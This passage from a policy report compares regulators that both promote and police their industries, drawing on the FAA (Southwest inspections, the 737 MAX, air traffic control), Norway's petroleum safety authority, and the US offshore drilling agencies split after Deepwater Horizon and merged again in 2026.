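Mary Schiavo, the Transportation Department's inspector general until 1996, and other critics argue that Congress meant to change only the wording. The conferees' report, which usually carries more weight than speeches by individual senators, largely supports her because it rules out any reorganisation. Schiavo is right about the FAA's structure, but her claim is a little too strong about its legal duties, because the new clause put safety first and an agency can change its priorities without changing its functions.

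The amendment also let the FAA keep weighing safety against cost, the practice Wyden objected to. In March 1997 Gerald Dillingham of the General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, told senators that further safety improvements might still be hard to justify under cost-benefit tests (Government Executive's *Flight Safety Worth the Price*, 1997). After a 1988 cargo fire on another airliner, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in holds like the one on ValuJet Flight 592. The FAA declined because it expected the cost to exceed the benefit, and it reversed that decision only after Flight 592 crashed. An agency with no promotional duty could have made the same decision for the same reason.

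Broderick resigned in June 1996 partly because Hinson was thinking of separating the certification of airlines from their inspection, according to Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996). That would have been a more substantial reorganisation than anything section 401 required. Other parts of the act gave the FAA more money and more freedom from the Transportation Department, but they did not separate promotion from safety.

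### Airlines as customers

In 2003, seven years after Congress deleted the word "promoting" from the FAA's mandate, the agency started a customer service initiative that treated the companies it regulated as customers and let them ask managers to review an inspector's decision.

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 of its Boeing 737s. The planes should have stayed on the ground until the airline inspected them, but an FAA supervisor let them keep flying, and they made more than 1,400 flights. Southwest later found cracks in six of them. The Southwest manager who dealt with the FAA was a former FAA inspector and a friend of the supervisor. Two FAA inspectors who had objected took the case to Congress. At hearings in 2008 Oberstar, by then chairman of the House transportation committee, described a "culture of coziness" (quoted in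 Stephen Mihm's Los Angeles Times column *The FAA has always been cozy with the aviation industry*). The FAA then became much stricter for a time, and that April American Airlines cancelled about 3,000 flights to recheck its planes' wiring.

The whistleblowers and former officials in Frontline's *The Cozy Relationship* blame the old dual mission for this culture. Schiavo told the same programme that FAA staff "might be good cheerleaders, but they're terrible cops" (Frontline's *Mary E. Schiavo*). Habits can persist after a law changes, and analysts had warned in 1996 that new wording would not change the agency's culture. But the customer service initiative was a new policy, so it is hard to explain as a holdover from the 1958 mandate.

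The FAA's leaders had a safety argument for staying on good terms with airlines. Nicholas Sabatini, who ran aviation safety at the agency until 2009, told PBS that airlines hold much useful safety data that no rule requires them to share. He said he had never seen a conflict between the FAA's two roles, and he noted that the law still directed it to "encourage" aviation. Randy Babbitt, the administrator in 2009, said in Frontline's *Randy Babbitt* that people "go silent" when a regulator only punishes. Congress had accepted this reasoning in 1996 when, in the section right after the one on the dual mandate, it barred the FAA from disclosing safety information that companies volunteered if disclosure would discourage them from sharing more.

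This kind of cooperation works only if the regulator checks what companies report. An airline that reports its own violation usually avoids a fine if it has stopped the violation. Southwest received this leniency while its uninspected planes were still carrying passengers.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA also relies on delegation, in which a company's own employees carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. The 1958 act already allowed this. For decades the FAA chose individual engineers at aircraft makers for this work, and they reported to the FAA. A 2005 FAA rule let companies choose and manage these employees themselves, and Boeing began doing so in 2009. A decade later, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work.

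One of the planes they worked on was the 737 MAX. Boeing had given it larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

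In September 2020, the House transportation committee's majority staff reported that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this and did not report it. The FAA had also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without understanding that Boeing had made the software much more powerful. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents doing delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure.

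Some failures had causes other than missing information. FAA specialists thought that debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, and they wanted Boeing to protect the cables better. Boeing objected, and FAA managers overruled the specialists.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each employee a company chooses for delegated work, and it penalises managers who interfere with those employees. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must examine new safety-critical features itself before delegating their approval. But Congress kept delegation and left the FAA's duty to encourage aviation in place.

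Putting the act into effect has been slow. The FAA did not issue its rule requiring aircraft makers to run formal safety management systems until 2024, and it gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply. Congress relaxed one of the act's deadlines in December 2022 so Boeing could seek approval for two more versions of the MAX without redesigning their cockpit alerts. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA limited Boeing's production and increased its inspections, but in September 2025 it again let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some of its own planes.

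### Mandate, expertise or Congress?

Congress had removed the word "promote" years before Southwest's missed inspections and the design of the MAX, so the word explains little about the FAA's conduct in those cases. The remaining duty to "encourage" aviation may have given managers an excuse for leniency, but it did not require them to let uninspected planes fly. The 1996 change shows that rewording the FAA's duties was not enough to change its behaviour, but it is weak evidence of what separating promotion from regulation would achieve, because the conferees did not want the agency to reorganise.

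Dependence on industry expertise explains the MCAS failure better. Unlike Boeing's engineers, the FAA's did not understand the software. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, estimated that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work it delegates. Mihm proposes giving a single agency, probably the NTSB, the power to write and enforce safety rules, and leaving promotion to the FAA. That would actually separate the two functions, but the new regulator would still need either thousands of engineers or Boeing's help. Canada had separated them before 1996, and its regulator still approved the MAX, relying heavily on the FAA's work.

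Lack of expertise can't explain the FAA's handling of the rudder cables or Southwest, though, because in both cases the agency's specialists saw the problem and their superiors overruled or ignored them. At Southwest, personal ties between the FAA and the airline probably mattered, which fits the theory of regulatory capture. The decision on the cables is more like the NRC's leniency at Davis-Besse, which a promotional duty can't explain because the NRC has none.

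Pressure from Congress best explains why delegation grew so much. Lawmakers repeatedly asked for faster certification without paying for enough staff to do the work inside the FAA. The 2018 law that required the secretary to defend American products abroad also pushed the FAA to delegate more. President Trump signed it on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash. An independent aviation regulator would still have depended on Congress for its budget and powers. These failures were serious, but they happened while fatal airline accidents in the United States were becoming rarer.

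### Running air traffic control and regulating it

The 1996 amendment did not address another conflict of interest at the FAA. The agency employs the country's air traffic controllers and also regulates the safety of their work. This differs from a dual mandate, because an agency with no interest in the growth of aviation could still be slow to find fault with its own controllers.

The two conflicts can reinforce each other, because airlines want controllers to keep traffic moving. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the Senate bill, *Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization Act of 1996* (1996), compared air traffic control to running "the production line for commercial airlines". It cited an industry estimate that delays cost $3.5 billion to $5 billion a year, a figure with no counterpart for prevented collisions.

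Canada dealt with the conflict by moving air traffic control out of its transport ministry. On 1 November 1996, about three weeks after the American amendment became law, a private non-profit company called Nav Canada took over air traffic control, while the ministry kept responsibility for safety. The United States kept both functions in the FAA but put them in separate divisions. In 2004 the FAA moved its controllers into an Air Traffic Organization with its own chief, and the next year it set up an office elsewhere in the agency to oversee them. The organization and the office both still report to the FAA administrator. Bills to move the controllers out of the FAA failed in Congress between 2016 and 2018.

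In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found 85 occasions in just over three years before the crash when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data, ran the control tower and had drawn the helicopter route. A regulator that did not run air traffic control or design routes would have had less reason to defend this one, but it would still have had to examine the data.

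## What did Norway gain by splitting its petroleum directorate in 2004?

The 2004 split gave Norway a safety regulator with a clearer role, but seems to have changed little about how that regulator supervised oil companies. Norway is still probably the most informative of the six cases about the effect of splitting an agency by itself because, unlike Britain, it made the split in a quiet period and kept most other things the same.

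### Three roles and two ministries

Norway had separated some of the promotional work from the start. In 1972 parliament divided responsibility for the oil business three ways, according to the history published by Havtil, as the safety regulator is now called. Parliament and the government would set policy, and the state oil company, Statoil, would look after the state's financial interests. The new Norwegian Petroleum Directorate (NPD) would advise the government and check that companies met their obligations.

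The NPD therefore never had to make a profit from oil. But it still had a dual mandate, because its stated purpose was to help create the greatest possible value for society from oil and gas while taking care of safety and the environment.

In 1977, the year of a blowout on the Bravo platform, the authorities decided to take offshore safety away from the industry ministry. Lindøe and Laudal (2004), in *Delingen av Oljedirektoratet* ("The division of the Petroleum Directorate"), write that people assumed the inspectors would have to leave the NPD too. Nobody formally made that decision. Instead, from 1979 the NPD reported to the labour ministry on safety and to the new petroleum ministry on resources, with a division for each. The two ministries had unequal control, since the petroleum ministry was still in charge of the NPD's administration.

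This joint agency could be tough on the industry. In the NPD's annual report for 2000, its director, Gunnar Berge, warned that breaking rules seemed to have become accepted practice offshore. His safety director, Magne Ognedal, later said that failure to improve could lead to shutdowns. In June 2002 the NPD told companies to plan for every offshore worker to sleep alone in a room, which was very hard to arrange on older platforms. A joint agency that neglected safety would hardly have confronted companies this way. However, the trade unions had pushed it to act, and government reports had already concluded that risks were rising, so it may have been too lenient earlier.

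In January 2001 the NPD abolished its two divisions and put their staff into self-managing teams, partly to bridge the divisions' different cultures. The number of managers responsible for staff fell from 40 to 10. Berge presented the merger as proof that the NPD wanted to consider safety and resources together, but less than two years later the government decided to separate them.

### A split on principle

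The decision of late 2002 was part of a review of nearly forty state inspectorates, in areas ranging from product quality to the media. Stortinget's *Innstilling fra familie-, kultur- og administrasjonskomiteen om statlige tilsyn*, a report by a committee of the Norwegian parliament, summarises the government's case. The government argued that an agency with several kinds of task may let one affect how it does another, and that the public has to trust that an inspectorate's judgments are professional ones. It thought the NPD's double reporting was a sign that its roles might conflict.

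The government wanted a regulator whose legitimacy and authority on safety nobody could dispute. According to Lindøe and Laudal, it conceded that the potential conflict between the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's roles had not caused a problem in any individual case the directorate had handled.

The oil companies' association, OLF, and the NPD's leaders opposed the split. Berge argued against it in public until parliament decided. He thought that anyone who produces oil has to keep weighing the value created against the damage an accident could do, and that a reorganisation could only change whether this was done locally or centrally. There was less debate inside the NPD because managers ordered the staff magazine not to print anything about the split. Its editor published a note regretting the order.

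The government had bundled the split with a plan to move seven inspectorates out of Oslo. Lindøe and Laudal found that arguments over jobs and locations left little room in the wider debate for questions of principle. Parliament approved the split on 6 June 2003.

### What the new agency received

The Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) opened on 1 January 2004. The labour ministry's founding resolution, *Etablering av Petroleumstilsynet og fastsettelse av instruks om koordinering av tilsynet* (2003), gave it power to write detailed rules, grant consents, issue orders, impose fines that mount until a company complies, and stop work. The PSA also took over safety oversight of seven onshore plants, including the Mongstad refinery, because companies increasingly monitored or controlled offshore equipment from shore. It received a few resources from the two agencies that had previously overseen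 those plants.

Most other arrangements stayed the same. The PSA was built around the safety side of the NPD, it reported to the same labour ministry as before, and the two agencies shared a site in Stavanger. The resolution required them to share information, lend each other experts and avoid duplicating administrative services. *Early years*, the PSA's own account, says that the agency's creation had "no immediate impact on the regulatory regime".

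The old purpose survived in both agencies. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate kept its statement of purpose word for word, including the reference to safety. The Petroleum Safety Authority had to hold companies to a high standard of safety and, by doing so, "also" help create the greatest possible value for society. Each agency now had a clear first priority and took the other agency's as its second.

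The split was a small change because the NPD's inspectors had already had their own minister for 25 years. Norway's experience is therefore weaker evidence of what would happen if a government split an agency whose safety staff answered only to the ministry that wanted more oil. Norway had also introduced new safety regulations in 2001 and begun an annual survey of risk levels around the same time, and any benefits from these could have appeared after 2004 and been mistaken for effects of the split. The split also undid the 2001 merger, so some of its effects may have come from ending a recent experiment with mixed teams.

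### Did the split make supervision stronger?

An early evaluation for the labour ministry, AGENDA Utredning & Utvikling's *Et helhetlig risikobasert tilsyn* (2007), concluded that the split had made the PSA's role more independent and that expertise was one of the PSA's main strengths. It drew on a survey of and interviews with oil companies and PSA staff. The finding on expertise weakens the objection that inspectors would lose their competence once they left the geologists' agency, though the two agencies still worked side by side.

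The consultants also found that the PSA still had to weigh safety against income, because both the oil company and the state would lose a lot of money if it shut down a platform. They thought the PSA was independent enough, but warned that its long and close relations with companies and unions would always put its independence at risk. Companies' good opinion of their regulator is also weak evidence that it is strict.

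The Auditor General's office (Riksrevisjonen) was much more critical. Its *Investigation of the PSA's follow-up of health, safety and environment*, which mainly covers 2013 to 2017, found that in the cases it examined the PSA had little effect on how companies dealt with safety problems. According to the oil workers' union SAFE (2019), these cases were the Goliat platform, the drilling rig Songa Endurance, and the land plants at Mongstad and Nyhamna. The PSA had let the oil company Eni start using Goliat before the platform was safe enough. The audit's press release, *Petroleumstilsynet har liten påvirkning på oljeselskapenes sikkerhetsarbeid* (2019), added that the PSA failed to uncover serious safety problems and did not use its sanctions when needed.

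Four cases are too few to show how the PSA performed on average, and the auditors thought it generally did a good job of following up accidents and reports of concern. But these were failures in a safety regulator's core work. By then the PSA had been a separate agency for at least nine years, with no leases to sell and under a ministry that had no oil policy to pursue.

A likelier cause is a method of supervision that Norway adopted long before the split. In 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed offshore workers, capsized and killed 123 people. In the following years Norway moved away from detailed checks by inspectors and made companies responsible for checking their own work, while the regulator examined their management systems. The Norwegian Government's *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry*, a chapter of a 2018 White Paper, explains that the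 PSA's consent to start up a platform expresses confidence in the operator, which is weaker than an approval. This approach can work well with a competent and honest company. But if inspectors do not check whether a company has fixed the faults they found, they may trust the wrong operator.

Goliat may also show how hard it is for any regulator to say no late in a project. The White Paper notes that the PSA has most influence while a company is still planning, and that major changes become harder after that. The platform was already finished when Eni asked for consent to start production. The American NRC, which was also separate from its industry's promoter, was similarly reluctant at Davis-Besse.

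The auditors also criticised the labour ministry for not collecting useful information about whether the PSA's work was effective. A minister who doesn't have to promote oil is free to put safety first, but may still not monitor the regulator closely. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, safety was no easier to measure after the split than before it. The ministry later commissioned the consultancy Safetec to evaluate the PSA's supervision.

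### A promise to be firmer

The PSA accepted much of the criticism. The White Paper had already judged that the Norwegian system worked well and should continue, but had also called for "strong and clear" supervision. In its annual report, *Årsrapport 2018*, the PSA acknowledged that the auditors had identified many of the same weaknesses. It promised that companies would notice more checks on whether they had corrected faults, and clearer use of sanctions. Anne Myhrvold, the director general, repeated the promise in the PSA's *Report from the Auditor General call for stricter supervision* (2019), but insisted that companies also had to accept their responsibility.

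Parliament also applied pressure. Its oversight committee held a public hearing, and its chairman, Dag Terje Andersen, wanted to know how the minister would make the PSA follow up its orders, according to Petro.no's *Vi har hatt for stor tillit til oljeselskapene* ("We have had too much trust in the oil companies").

Norway could make these demands without changing the PSA's structure or powers, because the PSA had been able to fine companies and stop their work since 2004. A joint agency could have received the same criticism and made the same promises, but the split may have made the weaknesses easier to see. Auditors could judge the PSA on safety alone, and it could not use good results in developing oil fields as an excuse.

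### Back under the energy minister

In 2023 Norway partly reversed the separation. On 11 May the petroleum and energy minister, Terje Aasland, took over responsibility for the PSA from the labour minister. The rest of the transfer took effect on 1 July, according to Olje- og energidepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev til Petroleumstilsynet for 2023* (2023). The safety agency and the resource agency have since reported to the same ministry, as Bud's Offshore Energy's *Norwegian Petroleum Directorate* (2023) pointed out.

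The government's main reason was security. Russia had invaded Ukraine, Europe needed Norwegian gas, and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre wanted one ministry in charge of protecting the petroleum industry. The Petroleum Safety Authority's *Petroleum and energy minister takes charge of PSA* (2023) also cites the general principle in Norwegian government that one minister should be responsible for a whole sector. The PSA kept all its powers, and the government proposed an extra 3.5 million kroner for the petroleum ministry's safety work.

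The 2023 transfer gave up a protection that the government had defended twenty years earlier. It had said then that it was important to keep safety inspectorates away from any ministry that owned the companies they inspected, was responsible for investment in them or ran industrial policy for their sector. It was so satisfied with the PSA's place under the labour ministry that it saw nothing to gain from moving it.

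Oddly, Norway kept the 2004 split but abandoned the separation of ministries that dated from 1979. In the old NPD, inspectors worked under a director who was also responsible for oil resources, but they could look to a labour minister for support. Inspectors now have a director concerned with safety, but disputes with the resource agency go to a minister responsible for both agencies. On paper, this resembles the American arrangement after 2010, with separate agencies in one ministry. Losing the separate ministry might matter less than it seems, because the labour ministry knew little about the PSA's effectiveness. It would matter most if the government badly wanted a field to keep producing and the regulator wanted to close it.

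In January 2024 the PSA became the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), and its ministry became the Ministry of Energy (Energidepartementet). Havtil still belongs to that ministry, which issued its standing instructions, *Hovedinstruks for Havindustritilsynet* (2025).

### Offshore wind, carbon storage and seabed minerals

Havtil's new name reflects the expansion of its work beyond oil and gas. According to its timeline, it became responsible for safety in carbon transport and storage in 2018, offshore renewable energy in 2020 and seabed mining in 2022. These are young industries that the government wants to build, as nuclear power was when the United States gave the AEC its dual mandate.

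Some of the language around these tasks sounds promotional. In *Petroleumstilsynet endrer navn til Havindustritilsynet* (Olje- og energidepartementet, 2023), the ministry said it wanted the new name to recognise the regulator's important tasks "in the development of new industries". Havtil's strategy commits it to contributing to the government's goal of a green transition. Its priorities for the year go a little further, saying that it will seek to "promote the green transition", but also note pressure on expertise (Havtil, 2026).

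This falls well short of a duty to get wind farms built, and writing safety rules for a new industry does help it to develop. The PSA's purpose also included a promotional phrase from the beginning. The shortage of expertise may be the more immediate problem, as it was when the FAA approved the 737 MAX. Havtil could draw on half a century of experience with oil, but it has to learn about seabed mining at the same time as the companies do, while answering to the ministry in charge of energy policy.

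## Why was the US offshore drilling agency split in 2010 and put back together in 2026?

The Obama administration broke up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of April 2010, which killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. In 2026 the Trump administration put offshore leasing and safety back in one bureau. Congress had never written the split into law, so an interior secretary could undo it with a signature. Norway's 2023 change was milder, since it left the safety regulator a separate agency.

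### The agency before the blowout

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) handled leasing, revenue and safety with about 1,600 employees. It collected about $13 billion a year, roughly 95 per cent of the Interior Department's revenue, according to the department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). Most of the revenue staff worked in Colorado and also handled royalties from onshore oil, gas and coal. The staff who handled offshore leasing and rig safety shared offices near the Gulf.

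Congress came to pay little attention to offshore regulation. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counted the hearings at which MMS staff testified. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 of them dealt substantially with offshore regulation. Between 1996 and 2009, only one dealt with regulation at all, and it was mostly about drilling on land. Meanwhile, Congress encouraged companies to drill in deeper water with a 1995 law that waived royalties on many new deep-water leases. Record lease sales followed in 1997 and 1998.

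The agency's budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation stayed flat or fell over those two decades, while deep-water production boomed, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. At a House of Representatives hearing after the blowout, lawmakers heard that MMS had struggled to recruit qualified engineers and inspectors.

MMS also tried to tighten its rules and failed. Under several administrations it tried to require every company to run a documented system for managing safety, but the industry's opposition delayed the rule until after the blowout. MMS also proposed making companies report more incidents so that it could look for trends, but dropped the proposal after the White House budget office agreed with the industry that it would cost too much. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled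 escapes of oil and gas, the data needed for precursor indicators. MMS thus tried harder to measure safety than Biber would expect.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had less excuse for its reviews of companies' plans. It accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the animals of the Gulf of Mexico and did not discuss how to stop a deep-water blowout, as The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported. A consultant had warned MMS six years earlier that blowout preventers, the valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency, might not work in deep water, but MMS required no changes.

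### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo, 49 miles off Louisiana in 5,000 feet of water. Oil and gas surged up the well and exploded. The rig burned and sank, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days.

The commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, which ran the well; Transocean, which owned the rig; and Halliburton, which supplied the cement meant to seal the well. It listed nine decisions that had increased the risk, each of which had a safer alternative. Seven of the decisions saved time. MMS had approved one of the other two, BP's plan to set a cement plug unusually deep, 3,000 feet below the seabed.

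The crew also misread a negative-pressure test, in which workers lower the pressure inside a well to see whether anything leaks in. MMS had no rule requiring this test or explaining how to do it, and no detailed rules on testing the cement. The commission described these gaps in its chapter on the agency, which a blog reproduced as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011).

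### What the commission recommended

In its January 2011 report, the commission said that MMS's three jobs needed different skills and created different cultures, and that combining them had led to "a confusion of goals" that left the agency more open to outside pressure. Politicians who wanted lease revenue and companies that wanted quicker permits both pushed MMS towards development. Bob Graham, a co-chair of the commission, described the result as "revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

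The commission also found a growing shortage of technical expertise. Interior's inspector general similarly found that inspectors were overwhelmed, poorly trained and without official procedures for some of their most important decisions (SEJ's *Report Finds Oil-Drilling Inspectors in Disarray*). Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) quotes a December 2010 report in which senior officials asked two inspectors how they would contain the spill if the government took over, and both said they would hire a major oil company. Their answer shows how dependent the regulator was on the industry, though it was probably sensible, since the government had no equipment for the job.

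As well as MMS, the commissioners blamed industry, members of Congress and several administrations for resisting or failing to support stronger rules and better-funded regulators. Reorganisation alone would not solve this, so they designed a safety agency that would be harder to pressure. It would have its own statute, a director with a fixed term, engineers on pay scales like the NRC's, and income from industry fees. At the time, inspection fees covered about 3 per cent of the offshore bureau's budget. The new agency would approve or refuse drilling permits and comment on leasing plans before the lease sales. Companies drilling in the deepest water or the Arctic would have to write a safety case, as in the North Sea.

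The agency would still have belonged to the Interior Department, because the commission wanted it to coordinate easily with the leasing office. Britain and Norway had put offshore safety under a different minister. The commission relied instead on legal protections within one department, and only Congress could make those permanent.

### The split, in stages

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar signed Order 3299 on 19 May 2010, two days before Obama created the commission, to divide what Salazar called MMS's "three distinct and conflicting missions". On 18 June he abolished MMS and moved its functions to an interim Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, according to the OCS Safety Oversight Board, an internal panel that reviewed offshore drilling.

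Revenue collection was easy to separate because its staff already worked apart from the rest of the agency. They became the Office of Natural Resources Revenue on 1 October 2010, under a different assistant secretary. A task force found 49 points at which leasing and safety depended on each other, and the interim bureau kept doing both until 1 October 2011. BOEM then took over leasing and the review of companies' exploration plans, while BSEE took over drilling permits, inspections and safety rules, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Completes Reorganization of the Former MMS* (2011).

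The final version of Salazar's order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), made an exception for wind farms. It left their safety regulation with BOEM, the leasing bureau, until there was enough activity to justify a transfer. The department thus kept a dual mandate for wind, the youngest offshore industry, while abolishing it for drilling.

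The commission's co-chairs welcomed the reorganisation but said it did not go far enough, because leasing and safety still answered to the same official below the secretary. Congress also never gave the safety bureau a law of its own. The House passed a bill in July 2010 that would have made the new structure statutory, but it was never enacted. In April 2012 the former commissioners complained that Congress had "yet to enact any legislation" in response to the spill (OSCA (2012)). In a later report card, covered by ISHN, the same group again criticised Congress for not making the department's safety improvements permanent.

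The government issued the important new rules before it separated leasing from safety regulation. In October 2010 the interim bureau set stricter standards for well design and blowout preventers, and required companies to have the safety management systems that MMS had wanted for years. The administration had also asked Congress for an extra $91 million for the department, partly to pay for the reorganisation. A joint agency could be strict just after a disaster, as Britain's energy department was when it ordered emergency valves after Piper Alpha.

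### Two objections to the split

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents government staff, attacked Salazar's plan the day after he announced it. PEER's *Why the Breakup of MMS Won't Work* argued that the conflicts were "merely elevated, not eliminated", because political appointees with energy and revenue targets would supervise all three new bodies. It said the same managers would carry out the same policies, and specialists who raised problems would still have no protection from retaliation. PEER wanted the government to study moving offshore safety to the Coast Guard and environmental protection to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, both outside the Interior Department.

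Carrigan has a different reason for doubting that the split could do much. He thinks MMS neglected safety mainly because politicians and the public wanted oil. The hearings and opinion polls support his view. In March 2010, more Americans prioritized energy production than the environment, by a margin of 7 percentage points. A month after the blowout, the environment led by 16 points. By March 2011, energy production led again, by 9 points.

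He also argues, as in his review with Poole, that MMS already kept revenue collection apart from safety oversight. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports his view that the two sides' main problem was sharing production data, which hurt tax collection more than safety. For years, Congress had criticised MMS's tax collection and hardly mentioned its safety work. The worst scandal also involved revenue staff. In 2008 the inspector general reported that employees who collected royalties in the form of oil and gas took gifts from companies, and that two had sexual relationships with industry contacts.

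Some of this argument is weaker than it seems. Safety inspectors misbehaved too. An investigation covering 2005 to 2007 found that inspectors had accepted gifts and let companies fill in their own inspection forms, and that one had inspected four platforms while negotiating for a job with the company that owned them (Newser's *Feds Let Big Oil Fill Out Own Inspection Forms*). Congress's silence is poor evidence that safety was in good order, since safety is harder to measure than revenue. His defence of the structure covers revenue collection but not leasing.

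Carrigan's point about political pressure is much stronger, and the commission largely agreed with it. But unlike Carrigan, the commission thought an agency's structure could help it resist that pressure, if Congress wrote the structure into law.

Nobody tested that, because the actual split was so slight. Carrigan cites a 2012 audit which found that BOEM and BSEE still shared a New Orleans office and a computer system, and that officials expected staff to "walk down the hall" to settle problems. He calls the breakup largely symbolic but sees some good in that, because a symbolic reform satisfies an alarmed public without locking in a policy that voters will soon stop wanting. This is a reasonable argument about democracy, but it is less reassuring about safety, because drilling remains just as dangerous after people stop worrying about it. A reform may help only if it outlasts the public's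 attention.

### How BSEE performed

The Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office) criticized the separate safety bureau, BSEE. Its 2016 report *Oil and Gas Management* found that BSEE still investigated accidents under policies and procedures from before the blowout. BSEE had no criteria for deciding when to warn a company and when to fine it, although investigators had asked for an assessment of its enforcement tools in 2010. It had hired a consultant to develop tools for streamlining enforcement but did not use them.

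BSEE also reversed one of its reforms. In 2011 it had made environmental staff in the regions report directly to headquarters, so that regional managers could not put development first. In February 2015 it made them report to the regional directors again, and GAO could find no clear reason for the change. In 2017 GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its High-Risk List of troubled government programmes.

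In March 2017 the National Academy of Public Administration praised BSEE's progress in becoming a more effective organisation, while GAO criticised its leaders for not following through on their plans, Bailey reported in Petroleum News. GAO's review is probably more reliable, because BSEE had commissioned the academy's. Auditors made a similar criticism of Norway's PSA in 2019, so a regulator can be bad at following up even when it has no leases to sell.

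The best evidence that the split made a difference comes from Walter Cruickshank, who worked for US offshore regulators for more than 40 years and once ran BOEM. He said that a separate BSEE automatically put a safety official in the regular meetings between bureau heads and the department's political leaders, whereas offshore safety had previously come up mostly after an accident (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). This is one man's recollection, but a shallow split could plausibly have had this effect. Cruickshank also thinks a joint agency can keep safety just as prominent if its leaders want to.

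### Order 3451

The idea of reuniting the bureaus arose soon after the split. The oil industry had long preferred a single agency, and Ryan Zinke, President Trump's first interior secretary, considered a merger in 2017. The White House announced one in April 2026 as part of its budget proposal. *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that some senators had not heard of the plan a week after the announcement. James Noe, a lobbyist for the offshore industry, said the push came from the government, which wanted to handle seabed mining efficiently, and not from oil companies.

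Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed Order 3451 on 10 July. It combines BOEM and BSEE into the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA), whose director is responsible for both leasing and safety. Existing regulations stay in force. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue remains separate, which Burgum says avoids conflicts of interest over revenue.

| | Commission's advice (2011) | BSEE (2011–2026) | MMA (since July 2026) |
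|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its own statute | Secretary's order | Secretary's order |
| Head of safety | Technical expert with a five- or six-year term, confirmed by the Senate | Director with no fixed term | Director who also runs leasing |
| Where leasing and safety first meet | Somewhere in the Interior Department, above both agencies | Assistant secretary | MMA director |
| Revenue | Separate office | Separate office | Separate office |

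Burgum's order gives other reasons for the merger besides ending duplication and easing coordination. The department could more easily move staff to where it needed them, and the two bureaus already shared locations in Louisiana, California, Alaska and the Washington area. A single bureau could consider safety at every stage, from the lease sale to the removal of an old platform. Burgum also argues that the safety rules introduced since 2010 protect workers however the department is organised, and that the merger will advance the administration's "energy dominance" policy.

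The complaint about duplication is believable, because two bureaus that shared a corridor and depended on each other at 49 points were bound to spend time on coordination. The commission knew this and accepted it in order to have a safety agency with its own leadership. Its plan would also have brought safety into leasing without a merger, by having the safety agency review lease sales in advance.

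The order's account of the disaster is more doubtful. Burgum writes that reviews found its root causes to be mainly operational failures by companies, "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS". He is right about the companies. Even the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017), which is hostile to the industry, notes that the commission called "failure of industry management" the clear root cause. But the commission also listed weaknesses of MMS, including its structure, and called for "fundamental reform" of how the government organised oversight. Safety regulators exist because companies make mistakes, so blaming the companies does not clear the regulator. However, the commission never showed that a separate agency would have prevented this blowout. Preventing it would have required a rule on pressure tests, which a separate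 agency might not have written either.

In the order, Burgum also describes the 2010 conflict more narrowly than Salazar or the commission did, chiefly as one between the people who regulated drilling and those who collected revenue. MMS had kept those two groups apart since the 1980s. The order abolishes the separation between leasing and safety, which the department created in 2011.

### Critics, staff cuts and the position in late 2026

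Richard Lazarus, the law professor who was the commission's executive director, called the merger a "stunning reversal" of commonsense recommendations. Representative Jared Huffman, a senior Democrat, said it was as if the administration had learned nothing from 2010. Juliette Kayyem, who helped run the federal response to the spill, expects licensing to "overwhelm" safety in a joint agency. She thinks people who complain about slowness misunderstand safety rules, which are meant to add friction. Republicans such as Senator John Cornyn replied that officials ought to consider safety anyway when they sell leases.

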